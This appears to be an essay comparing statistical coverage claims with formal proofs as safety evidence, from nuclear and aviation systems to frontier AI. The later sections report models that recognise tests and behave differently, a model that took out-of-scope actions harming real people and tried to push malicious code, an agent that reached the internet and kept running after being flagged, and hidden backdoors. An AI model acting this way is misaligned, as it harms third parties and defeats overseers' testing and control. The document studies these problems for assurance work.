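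In Hansard (1989), the record of Parliament, a minister says the reactor has a computer-based primary protection system for all faults and a secondary system without computers for "the less unlikely faults". Rarer faults have less need of a backup. Suppose the primary system fails once in 1,000 demands. If a fault occurs once a year, the primary system alone would leave the reactor unprotected once in 1,000 years, which is far too often. Adding an independent backup of the same quality would reduce that to once in a million years. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 years, the primary system alone would leave the reactor unprotected only once in ten million years.

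The primary system's claimed failure probability was 10⁻³ per demand, and engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support it. If the system passed all 5,000, the zero-failure rule gives 99.3% confidence that the true probability is no higher than 10⁻³. Supporting 10⁻⁴ with the same confidence would take 50,000 demands without a failure.

British nuclear regulators have generally accepted no claim below 10⁻⁴ failures per demand for a system that depends on software, however good the evidence, and the international standard IEC 61226 suggests a similar figure. Redundant hardware doesn't remove this limit. Each protection system has four channels and acts when two of them agree, but a mistake in shared software affects all four. *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) explains that the failure rates assigned to such common causes, not random failures,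 limited the claimed reliability.

The tests were only part of the evidence. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation until the operator had made an acceptable safety case. The title of Ward (1993), *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*, indicates that specialists also analysed the finished code without running it.

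British nuclear companies still combine evidence in this way. EDF Energy (2024) describes an argument with two independent legs. One assesses how well the manufacturer developed the system, and the other consists of checks by the operator or its agent, which may include statistical tests, code analysis and the record of prior use. At the Dungeness B station, engineers ran 395 statistical tests on another software-based system without a failure, enough for 98% confidence that the failure probability was at most one in 100.

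For a later reactor design, the UK EPR, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wanted the independent checks done on the final version of the software. Under that rule, a developer who retrained a network would have to repeat the checks.

A learned controller could follow the same pattern, pairing a modest statistical claim for the network with a simple backup of a different kind. The statistical claim would be harder to support than at Sizewell, because nuclear engineers can describe a reactor fault by how a limited number of temperatures, pressures and flows change over time, while camera images have no similarly short list of variables.

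### Where ALARP is weakest

The employer's calculation depends on a credible estimate of the contact rate, and for a learned controller that estimate may be badly wrong. In the taxiing example, a change in the share of wet tarmac could raise the failure rate twentyfold. ONR research concluded that no single method is enough to estimate software reliability accurately.

HSE puts the burden of uncertainty on the employer. In its guidance for major-hazard sites, it accepts that accident frequencies can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. When the uncertainty is large, it expects employers to adopt any measure that looks reasonable at first sight. The employer can also calculate how large an error in the estimate would change the decision. If only deaths are counted, the sensor's ratio falls from 8.5 to 2 when the true contact rate is about four times the best estimate. An assessor who thinks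 an error that large is plausible has good reason to insist on the sensor.

Yi Dong, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have recently tried to improve the estimate itself. Their framework divides a safety target for the whole system into reliability requirements for its learned components. They then estimate a classifier's failure rate from how often each kind of input occurs in use and how robust the classifier is to small changes in it. This gives an ALARP calculation a better starting point, but the result still depends on knowing the operational distribution.

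A developer could also use ALARP to avoid a feasible proof. Suppose an engineer could spend £100,000 trying to prove that the robots' emergency stop works from every state in a model, with a one-in-five chance of finding a fault that causes half of the risk. At the upper bound, fixing the fault would prevent 0.025 deaths over ten years, so the attempt would prevent an expected 0.005 deaths. The cost would be £20 million per death prevented, nearly nine times the official value, and the employer might reasonably refuse to pay.

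The calculation changes if the developer sells the same robots to 1,000 such sites. One proof would then cost £20,000 per death prevented, and refusing to attempt it would be indefensible. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 places duties on manufacturers as well as employers, so an assessor should ask whether the developer compared costs and benefits for one employer's site or for all the sites it supplies. In its guidance for major-hazard sites, HSE also expects employers to adopt new technology unless they can show gross disproportion "unequivocally". If proofs of this kind become recognised good practice, developers will have to provide them without a separate cost-benefit calculation for each one.

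A harder objection to answer is that the people at risk may not have agreed to it. The employer profits from robots that may injure the workers. HSE's upper limits protect individuals whatever the benefits to others, but they are loose. The official value of preventing a death doesn't show consent either. HSE explained in 2001 that a value of £1 million means an average person would pay about £10 to reduce the risk of death by one in 100,000. That average doesn't show whether a particular technician accepts the risk, or could refuse it without losing the job.

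Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli, John McDermid and Marten Kaas proposed in 2023 that developers of AI and autonomous systems make a separate ethical argument, justifying how benefits and residual risks are distributed among the people affected and showing respect for their autonomy. This makes it harder to overlook an unfair distribution because the average is good, but it gives the assessor no rule for deciding how much unfairness is too much.

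With learned controllers, every robot running the same software can also fail at the same time. Suppose that 1,000 sites like this one receive the same updates, and that once in 1,000 years a bad update kills 50 people before anyone can withdraw it. This adds only 0.05 expected deaths a year across 200,000 workers. Each worker's annual risk of death rises by 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is well inside the broadly acceptable region, so the shared failure would barely change an assessment of individual risk.

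HSE has a separate criterion for large accidents, which treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. The bad update's expected frequency would be five times that rate. HSE wrote the criterion for single major industrial sites, so it doesn't strictly apply to a fleet spread over 1,000 warehouses, but the public would probably see 50 deaths from one update as a single disaster.

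The developer can reduce this risk cheaply by installing each update at ten sites and waiting before sending it to the rest. The delay works only if the fault appears quickly. A fault that depends on the date or on winter light could go unnoticed at the first ten sites and then appear everywhere at once.

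## Whether coverage can stand in for a worst-case proof

A coverage claim limits only the share of runs that fail, not how many fail together or how much harm they do. The claim can still be true when a software update fails at 1,000 warehouses on the same winter afternoon. A critic can therefore argue that coverage should never replace a sound bound in a high-consequence system, however small ε is.

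### The argument against substitution

The argument has four premises:

1. In a high-consequence system, the harm comes from the runs that the claim leaves uncovered.
2. An adversary can look for those runs, and a common cause can produce many of them at once.
3. The value of ε applies only to the stated distribution, and nobody knows the real distribution exactly.
4. The claim gives no reason why the uncovered runs fail and no limit on how badly they fail.

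A sound bound leaves no runs uncovered within its model, so the critic concludes that coverage can't do its job.

Researchers who use both methods acknowledge that sampling can miss violations. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes two ways of certifying learned controllers and notes that the sampling-based one does not rule out a set of states that violates the safety conditions. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), a study of networks that choose settings for power grids, warns that sampling may miss the rare inputs where violations are most severe. The worst-case violations proved in the study were larger than any in the test data. The researchers then trained networks to reduce them, which cut the worst violations of generator power limits by at least 55% in one type of network.

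A developer can make a separate coverage claim for severe failures, but needs a great many runs to show that severe failures are rarer than mild ones. The taxiing developer's 13,809 clean runs support the same ε for straying 8 metres from the centreline as for straying 30 metres.

### Searching backwards from a collision

The neural version of ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system, is a good test of the argument because engineers have both simulated it and searched it for worst cases. Once a second, the system advises the drone to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that the drone is clear of conflict. Its networks take up a thousandth of the space that the early prototype's lookup table did. The results below are about these networks, not the approved ACAS X tables.

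Many researchers have checked single outputs of these networks. One rule they test is that "clear of conflict" should never get the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks break this rule, one for at least 2.35% of the relevant inputs. But one bad output needn't cause a collision, because the advice can change a second later. The analysis therefore has to cover the closed loop.

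Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, started from every possible near collision, meaning the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and have lost vertical separation. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so the networks could receive only a finite number of inputs. For each group of near-collision states, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They ran the networks on every grid point there, kept the points that produced the advice leading to the collision, and went back another second.

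If every such trail dies out, the rounded system is safe. If a trail leads back to two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active, an ordinary encounter can end in a near collision. Bak and Tran replayed each such start with the original networks, without rounding, to check that the failure was real.

The coarsest grid gave 1,267,200 groups of near-collision states. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually took less than a minute to find a starting state from which the original system also failed. The search assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, a pilot who followed the advice instantly, and another aircraft that flew straight at constant speed, so neither sensor noise nor a slow pilot can explain these failures.

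In one case, the drone was already moving clear of the other aircraft's course when the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Those two angles are the same direction, but the number that the network receives jumps sharply. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. An engineer can respond by changing how the network receives angles, whereas a failure rate alone would not point to a possible cause.

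For comparison, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters for each of two situations.

| | Aircraft stay at the same height | Aircraft converge in height |
|---|---|---|
| Near collisions per batch, on average | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest drone in a simulated near collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest drone in a near collision reported from the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

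When the aircraft converged in height, at least 93 of the 100 batches contained no near collision at all.

If a developer had tested these networks with 13,809 random encounters at the same height, the test would have had an 85% chance of finding nothing wrong. The resulting claim of at most one near collision in 1,000 encounters would have been true, since the actual rate was 88 times lower. But the system would still sometimes steer a drone into danger that it had already avoided.

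The low rate does not protect against an adversary, because anyone with a copy of the networks can run the same search. The rate also depends heavily on the mix of encounters. In simulated near collisions at the same height, the drone's average speed was 133 feet a second, in a sample that covered speeds from 100 to 1,200. If nearly all of these near collisions involve drones slower than 220 feet a second, an operator whose drones never fly faster than that would have about nine times the simulated rate. However, the other aircraft in these cases averaged nearly 600 knots, and a small drone seldom meets anything that fast. Without traffic data, nobody can tell whether the real rate is above or below the simulated one.

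So all four premises hold for ACAS Xu. The networks are small and take only a few inputs, and the aircraft's motion is well understood. A developer who offers only a coverage claim for such a system has skipped a search that takes minutes.

### Proving a limit on a probability

A developer can also prove an upper limit on the probability of failure, without sampling. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, did this for networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend, loosely modelled on ACAS X. (Sydney Katz also led the taxiing proof that used generated images.)

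They divided the possible heights, vertical speeds and times into cells. For each cell, a verification tool listed all the advice that the network might give anywhere inside it. They then assumed probabilities for how both aircraft would accelerate, and worked backwards from a near collision with

P(c) = max_{a ∈ A_c} Σᵢ pᵢ · max_{c′ ∈ Cᵢ} P(c′).

P(c) is the upper limit for cell c, and A_c is the set of advice the network might give there. The aircraft make response i with probability pᵢ, and Cᵢ contains every cell that response could take them to. Both maximums use the worst option, so under the assumed model the result can be too high but never too low.

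With 40 seconds left before the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally, the probability of a near collision is at most 0.0605 from every start, not just on average, and at most 0.0473 if both aircraft are in level flight. The calculation took about 10 days on nine processor cores. It used no sampling, so it gives a probability bound ε with no confidence parameter β.

The limit of 0.0605 is too high to satisfy a certifier. If an aircraft had one such encounter every 1,000 flight hours, that limit would allow a near collision every 16,500 hours. Simulations and the original lookup table gave similar probabilities, so the mathematics is probably not why the figure is high. The pilot is assumed to accelerate against the advice 20% of the time, and the other aircraft is assumed to change its vertical speed at random.

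Katz and colleagues call their pilot model conservative, but it draws a new acceleration independently every second. With a 0.2 chance of going the wrong way each second, the chance of doing so for ten seconds in a row is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. A confused pilot may do this far more often. The proof therefore replaces uncertainty about the distribution of the test sample with uncertainty about the distribution of pilot and other-aircraft behavior.

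Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, checked whether similar networks ever gave advice outside the conditions under which Jeannin and colleagues had proved it safe. There is one network for each previous piece of advice. With the other aircraft in level flight, two of the eight networks they checked were safe for an unlimited time and six were not. For those six they listed every unsafe region, up to 49,428 for a single network. In one example, a network told a climbing aircraft to descend, and a near collision followed six seconds later.

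An engineer can use that list to repair the networks, but needs probabilities like those in the earlier study to compare the networks with a failure-rate target. Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship, and it performed very well on average even though they proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space. It could fail in unlikely gusts. Whether that justifies rejecting the airship depends on how unlikely those gusts are, which the proof doesn't establish.

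### What a proof leaves open

A proof also holds only for the model it covers. Bak and Tran proved that the rounded ACAS Xu is safe when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second. That result doesn't cover the original networks, a noisy sensor or an aircraft that turns. They also proved the rounded system safe when both aircraft fly at about 200 feet a second, in the same plane or converging. An engineer who had checked only those speeds would have had a valid proof, even though the system is dangerous at some others.

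The specification can be wrong too. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled in 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the main displays while the pilots were trying to recover. Because the error was in the specification, a proof that the software met it would still have succeeded.

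This reply weakens the objection about uncertain distributions but doesn't make the two kinds of evidence equal. To prove that a braking backup works, an engineer needs to know the least grip the tarmac will ever provide. To support a coverage claim, the engineer also needs to know how often each level of grip occurs. Limits are usually easier to check than frequencies, and an operator can enforce them, for example by banning the system on ice.

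It is often unclear what a proof about a network that uses camera images would have to show. The natural requirement for the taxiing network is that its estimate is nearly right for every image of the taxiway, but nobody can define that set of images. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby set out the position that engineers can't assure the accuracy of a picture of the world built by machine-learned perception. If that position is right, a certifier who insists on a proof for the camera network is refusing the system. Refusing may be the correct decision, but the certifier should present it as a refusal, not as a request for more evidence.

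Sound bounds can also reject safe systems. In a simplified version of their problem, Katz and colleagues first calculated an upper limit of 1.0 on the probability of a near collision, which ruled nothing out. Dividing the space more finely lowered the limit for the same network to 0.372, then 0.0305 and finally 0.0268. An assessor who had stopped at the first result would have rejected the network without good reason. A yes-or-no analysis will usually label the system unsafe, because some sequence of accelerations, however improbable, leads to a collision.

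*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit for this kind of reachability analysis at hundreds of neurons, because the bounds loosen as networks grow. The planners it studies have millions of neurons.

### The probability that a proof is wrong

Littlewood and Rushby treat a proof as strong but fallible evidence. They call software *perfect* if it will never suffer a critical failure. Software that engineers have kept very simple and formally verified is "possibly perfect", and an assessor can assign a probability that it isn't perfect. That probability accounts for possible mistakes in the specification, the proof and the tools.

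They apply this to a system with two channels, either of which can make it safe. Channel A is complex and fails on a share p_A of demands. Channel B is simple and has probability p_B of being imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does. Then

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

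Multiplying two failure rates would be wrong, because the same wet tarmac can defeat both channels. Here the multiplication is valid because B either has a flaw or doesn't before the demand arrives. A difficult demand can make A fail, but it can't put a flaw into B. (A backup that is known to fail on wet tarmac has p_B = 1 and earns no credit.)

An assessor doesn't know p_A and p_B exactly, and doubts about one may spread to the other. If A fails in testing because the developer misunderstood the task, B may rest on the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for causes common to both channels, and use the assessor's estimates P_A and P_B for the rest:

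P(system fails) ≤ C + (1−C) × P_A × P_B.

With their example values of C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², this gives

10⁻⁵ + (1−10⁻⁵) × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵.

They derive a formula of the same shape for a simple monitor that watches a complex system, which is closer to the taxiing aircraft with its braking backup. If the assessor takes the developer's ε of one in 1,000 as P_A and keeps the other two values, the limit is one excursion in 50,000 runs. That is 50 times better than the network alone but still twice the most lenient target of 10⁻⁵ per flight. Making the network ten times better would only lower the limit to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, because C would then account for most of it. The developer would do better to look for shared causes of failure, such as a wrong airport map that causes errors in both the network and the monitor.

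A shared cause of this kind stopped two engines of an Airbus A340 over Europe in 2005, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. A separate computer was monitoring the fuel level, but the designers had set the warning system to ignore it unless both main fuel computers had failed. The main computer in charge was still classed as healthy, although its commands were not reaching the pumps, so the warning system ignored the separate computer.

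The value of P_B is the weakest part of the calculation. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing them. P_B is the probability that the backup is flawed at all, not how often it fails, and any flaw would be present in every aircraft on every day. At an airport with 200 runs a day, an assessor who accepts a P_B of 10⁻² is accepting a 99% chance that the backup works and a 1% chance that excursions happen as often as every five days. Introducing the system at one airport first would help to show whether the backup works.

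### Where a mixed demand is reasonable

Each premise is stronger for some systems than for others.

| Premise | Strongest for | Weakest for |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is in the uncovered runs | Catastrophic failures, where no feasible test reaches the target | Failures mild enough for testing to reach the target |
| Someone or something can seek them out | Drones and road vehicles that strangers can approach; large fleets with the same software | Closed sites where the developer tests each condition separately |
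| The distribution is uncertain | New uses with no operating records | Places with good records and enforceable limits |
| Nobody knows why runs fail or how badly | Tests without failures, which leave nothing to examine | Slow machines whose physical limits cap the damage |

For a small controller with numerical inputs, such as neural ACAS Xu, a certifier can reasonably demand a worst-case search of the closed loop as well as a failure rate. If the search finds a collision, the developer should have to fix the controller or show that the collision can't occur in service, even if the average failure rate meets the target.

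The taxiing aircraft example justifies requiring a proof for the braking backup and a coverage claim for how often the backup has to intervene. If the backup is sound, even a tenfold error in the coverage claim mostly means more unplanned stops. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue for this order of priorities in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, which they call the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI".

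A similar approach can work for a large learned planner. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* leaves the planner unverified and adds a small controller that follows its plans. The proof bounds how far the robot can stray from a plan, so the robot can reject any plan that passes too close to an obstacle. This check still requires the obstacles' locations, and if those come from a neural network that processes camera images, the developer needs a coverage claim for that network.

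The two kinds of evidence are hard to combine in larger systems. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that even a small probability of error in a learned component complicates verification methods for traditional software, which rely on each component meeting its specification. The two-channel formula avoids this problem only because channel B doesn't depend on channel A being right.

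A car in traffic seldom has a channel like that, because a backup that steers around a pedestrian has to detect the pedestrian first, probably with another learned network. That backup can't plausibly be perfect, so the developer has two failure rates that can't simply be multiplied. A proof can still cover the driving decisions, but the objection that the harm lies in the uncovered runs applies fully to perception. No available proof will remove that risk, so the certifier has to decide whether it is tolerable.

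## Whether guarantees for frontier AI must be probabilistic

Frontier AI models write code, send messages and use whatever tools their operators connect, so nobody can specify all the states they might bring about and mark the safe ones, the way engineers can for an aircraft on a taxiway. Researchers disagree about whether a developer could ever prove such a model safe, or could at best give a probability that it is.

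### Proofs on demand

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that safety guarantees for AI should be proofs. It argues that a model's computations can harm people only through the actions they lead to, and that physical, digital and social systems can be modelled precisely enough to define which actions are off-limits. A checker could then block any action the model recommends without a valid safety proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the model can find the proofs even if nobody understands or trusts it.

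Critics mostly attack the assumption about precise models. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for a prover to work from, and a proof about a real situation would also need accurate measurements of its initial conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that one group of proposals asks for "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He likes the idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety.

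The main obstacle to proving that a frontier AI is safe is now stating exactly what to prove, rather than finding the proof. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, with 10,000 AI agents working together. The agents had an exact statement to prove, which is missing for a claim such as "this action will harm nobody."

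There are also mathematical arguments against perfect guarantees. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. They prove that a system that is both can't always match human ability. The proof resembles Turing's argument about the halting problem. A program can ask the AI whether the program itself will ever stop, then run forever if the AI answers "yes" and stop if it answers "no" or declines to answer. Either answer would be false, so a safe AI has to decline. The program then stops, and a person who trusts the AI can work this out in advance although the AI can't say so.

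This result weakens the case for requiring proofs less than it seems to. A certifier doesn't need a system to answer every question and may accept one that declines when it has no proof, just as a taxiing aircraft can stop when its monitor's output is uncertain.

### A bound relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) requires less than Tegmark and Omohundro do, although both are among its co-authors. Its guarantee needs a *world model*, which describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects, and a *verifier*, which shows how far the AI meets the specification within the model. The strongest guarantee is a proof that covers all inputs. A proved upper limit on the probability of a violation also qualifies, as does an estimate of such a limit that converges with more computation.

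The proof for the taxiing network fits this scheme. Its world model consists of the equations of motion and the trained image generator, and its specification is a limit on distance from the centreline. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 (none) to level 5 (no model needed, because the specification holds in every possible world). A trained black-box simulator ranks at level 1.

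The specification is much harder to write for a chatbot. Whether a piece of advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. On a separate scale for specifications, handwritten rules for limited properties are at level 3, and a complete encoding of everything people might want is at level 7.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty. For example, it can list everything people might do without assigning a probability to each action. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must have a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a safety guarantee has to cover every route to harm, while an attacker needs to predict only one that works.

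A proof within an uncertain model gives only a probability that the real system will meet its specification. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps. The real system then meets the specification with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps and ε = 10⁻⁴, that is about 90%. Establishing this ε at 95% confidence by comparing the model's predictions with what happened takes 29,956 independent comparisons without a mismatch, the same number as for a coverage claim. Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), similarly argues that a proof may stop being relevant when physicists next revise their theories.

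### Bounding harm across rival theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues start with many theories of how the world works rather than a single world model. They give each theory a prior probability and update these probabilities as data arrive. Before the agent acts, a guardrail estimates how likely harm would be under each theory.

The true theory, i*, is unknown, but its probability is unlikely to collapse. If i* generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior probability doesn't rise on average. A general inequality then says that the reciprocal has a chance of at most δ of ever exceeding 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1−δ, the posterior of i* never falls below δ × P(i*), and

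P(harm) ≤ maxᵢ [ P(i | data) × P(harm | i) ] / (δ × P(i*)).

This is another two-parameter statement. The right-hand side plays the part of ε, and δ plays the part of β.

Suppose the true theory had a prior of one in a million and δ = 0.01. The denominator is then 10⁻⁸. If a theory that predicts certain harm still has a posterior of 10⁻¹⁰, the limit on the probability of harm is at least 1%. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the data would have to reduce the posterior of every such theory to below 10⁻¹⁴.

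Unlike a coverage claim, the bound holds at all times at once, so a developer can't invalidate it by collecting more data after a disappointing result. It also doesn't require future situations to resemble past ones. However, the true theory has to be among the candidates, and someone has to assign it a prior. A prior of one in a billion instead of one in a million makes the limit 1,000 times higher. An assessor can check a sampling procedure by reading the code, but has no comparable way to check the prior of an unknown theory. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop AI along these lines.

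### Where Safeguarded AI has gone

The largest attempt to put Dalrymple's ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple, its first director, hoped such a demonstration would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

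ARIA (2025) explained in November why it had stopped selecting a team to develop the machine-learning part. Dalrymple had come to expect that ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the capabilities the team was meant to create. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, moves the £18 million for that work to tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and has shifted the aim to making society more resilient. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

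The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. The projects cover code that runs on millions of Android devices, as well as software that contains AI agents.

The programme's thesis still mentions probabilistic specifications, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. But its new projects are about computer systems, where engineers can describe the object of a proof almost exactly. This is the use of formal methods that Hatfield-Dodds supports.

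Like the braking backup for the taxiing aircraft, a proved container would support a claim about an AI agent that holds whatever its neural network does. That claim would still depend on where the engineers draw the container's boundary. In September 2026, a research agent at OpenAI got limited internet access through a faulty network setting, according to 日本時事新聞. A proof covering only the container's software would have remained valid, because the fault was outside that software.

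### Test runs that a model can recognise

A coverage claim depends on test runs that resemble real use, but a frontier model can detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Suppose a model recognises 99% of its tests and always behaves well in those, but behaves in the other 1% as it would in real use. Of 13,809 clean tests, only about 138 are informative, and they support ε = 0.095, the same bound as the low-sun runs. A developer can look up which runs had low sun but has no such record of which tests the model recognised. If the model recognises every test, the clean tests give no bound.

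An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, shows that models can also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the most severe case, in which the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

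If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the rate of such behaviour is 10% to 36%. That rate applies only to the test conditions, because AISI had given the model internet access and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

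In these experiments, a model's descriptions of its situation often didn't reliably predict its behavior. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by sorting runs according to whether the model's output describes them as tests and then reweighting them, as one can with wet and dry runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A test record with no bad behaviour is weaker evidence. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models and found no confirmed sabotage, but evaluators can't use the zero-failure rule to derive a failure rate for real use from that result without evidence that the models behave the same way outside tests.

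Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in AISI's scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is better training or more awareness of being tested. Both explanations predict clean test runs, so repeating the same test can't show which is correct.

Making tests harder to recognise would help but is difficult. In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, an agent in a sandbox worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator despite countermeasures. Replaying records of real work, as OpenAI does with logs from its coding tool Codex, is more realistic, but it has the same closed-loop weakness as replay for warehouse robots.

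### Forecasting outputs too rare to sample

Even if a model behaved identically in tests and in use, there might be too few tests to find its rarest harmful outputs. If ten million test queries produce no harmful outputs, the rate of such outputs is at most 3 × 10⁻⁷ at 95% confidence. A service that handles a billion queries a day could still produce 300 harmful answers daily.

In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to forecast harmful outputs. A model's answers to the same query can vary, so each query has its own probability of producing a given harmful output. They estimated this probability for a modest sample of queries and measured how the highest values rose with sample size. Extreme-value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood, suggests that this rise often follows a simple curve. They extended the curve to predict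 the highest probabilities among up to 1,000 times more queries than they had sampled.

In tests of dangerous requests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. If a developer multiplies each forecast by ten, it becomes a valid upper limit in at least 86% of such cases. That is useful for deciding which failures to look for before release, but it is weak evidence compared with the 95% confidence usual for a coverage claim. The forecast also assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but people who want a harmful answer will look for the queries most likely to produce one.

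Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center studied a related problem in 2024, using small language models and outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The most accurate method they tried was importance sampling, which draws inputs likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for that bias. The correction is possible only because they had specified the input distribution exactly, which no developer can do for the public's questions.

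Extrapolation also can't reveal a failure with a separate cause. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without its trigger. The developer could sample any number of ordinary queries without finding a hint of it.

### Risk thresholds that set no rate

The documents companies use to decide whether to release a model mostly avoid these estimates. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for what a model can do. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and for a "Critical" model it also requires safeguards during development. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated a model Critical for cybersecurity because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Evaluators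 can test for that ability, but the rating doesn't estimate how often someone would use it to cause harm.

Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's framework for complying with European and Californian rules counts a risk as systemic if one incident could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. This definition covers only severity, whereas HSE's criterion for large accidents also sets a maximum frequency.

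The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring a rate. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and compare the result with acceptance criteria they set themselves. The estimate can be a number or a category such as "unlikely".

In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that companies set limits on the probability of harm and use them to choose capability thresholds. They recommended still basing most decisions on the thresholds, because risk estimates are unreliable. Although he prefers proofs, Tegmark called in 2025 for companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a highly advanced AI. He cited the example of the physicist Arthur Compton, who said he had approved the first nuclear test after learning that the odds of a runaway reaction were slightly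 less than one in three million.

### Safety cases and who judges them

Safety cases are moving from proposal to practice. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers use them for major decisions such as deployment, and that regulators use them to check compliance. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

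OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the safeguards such a case would rely on. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. At each stage, OpenAI combines the model's training, isolation, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. OpenAI gives response times for these safeguards, rather than the failure rate an aviation rule would give. A central system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞 reports that when the research agent reached the internet in September, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours.

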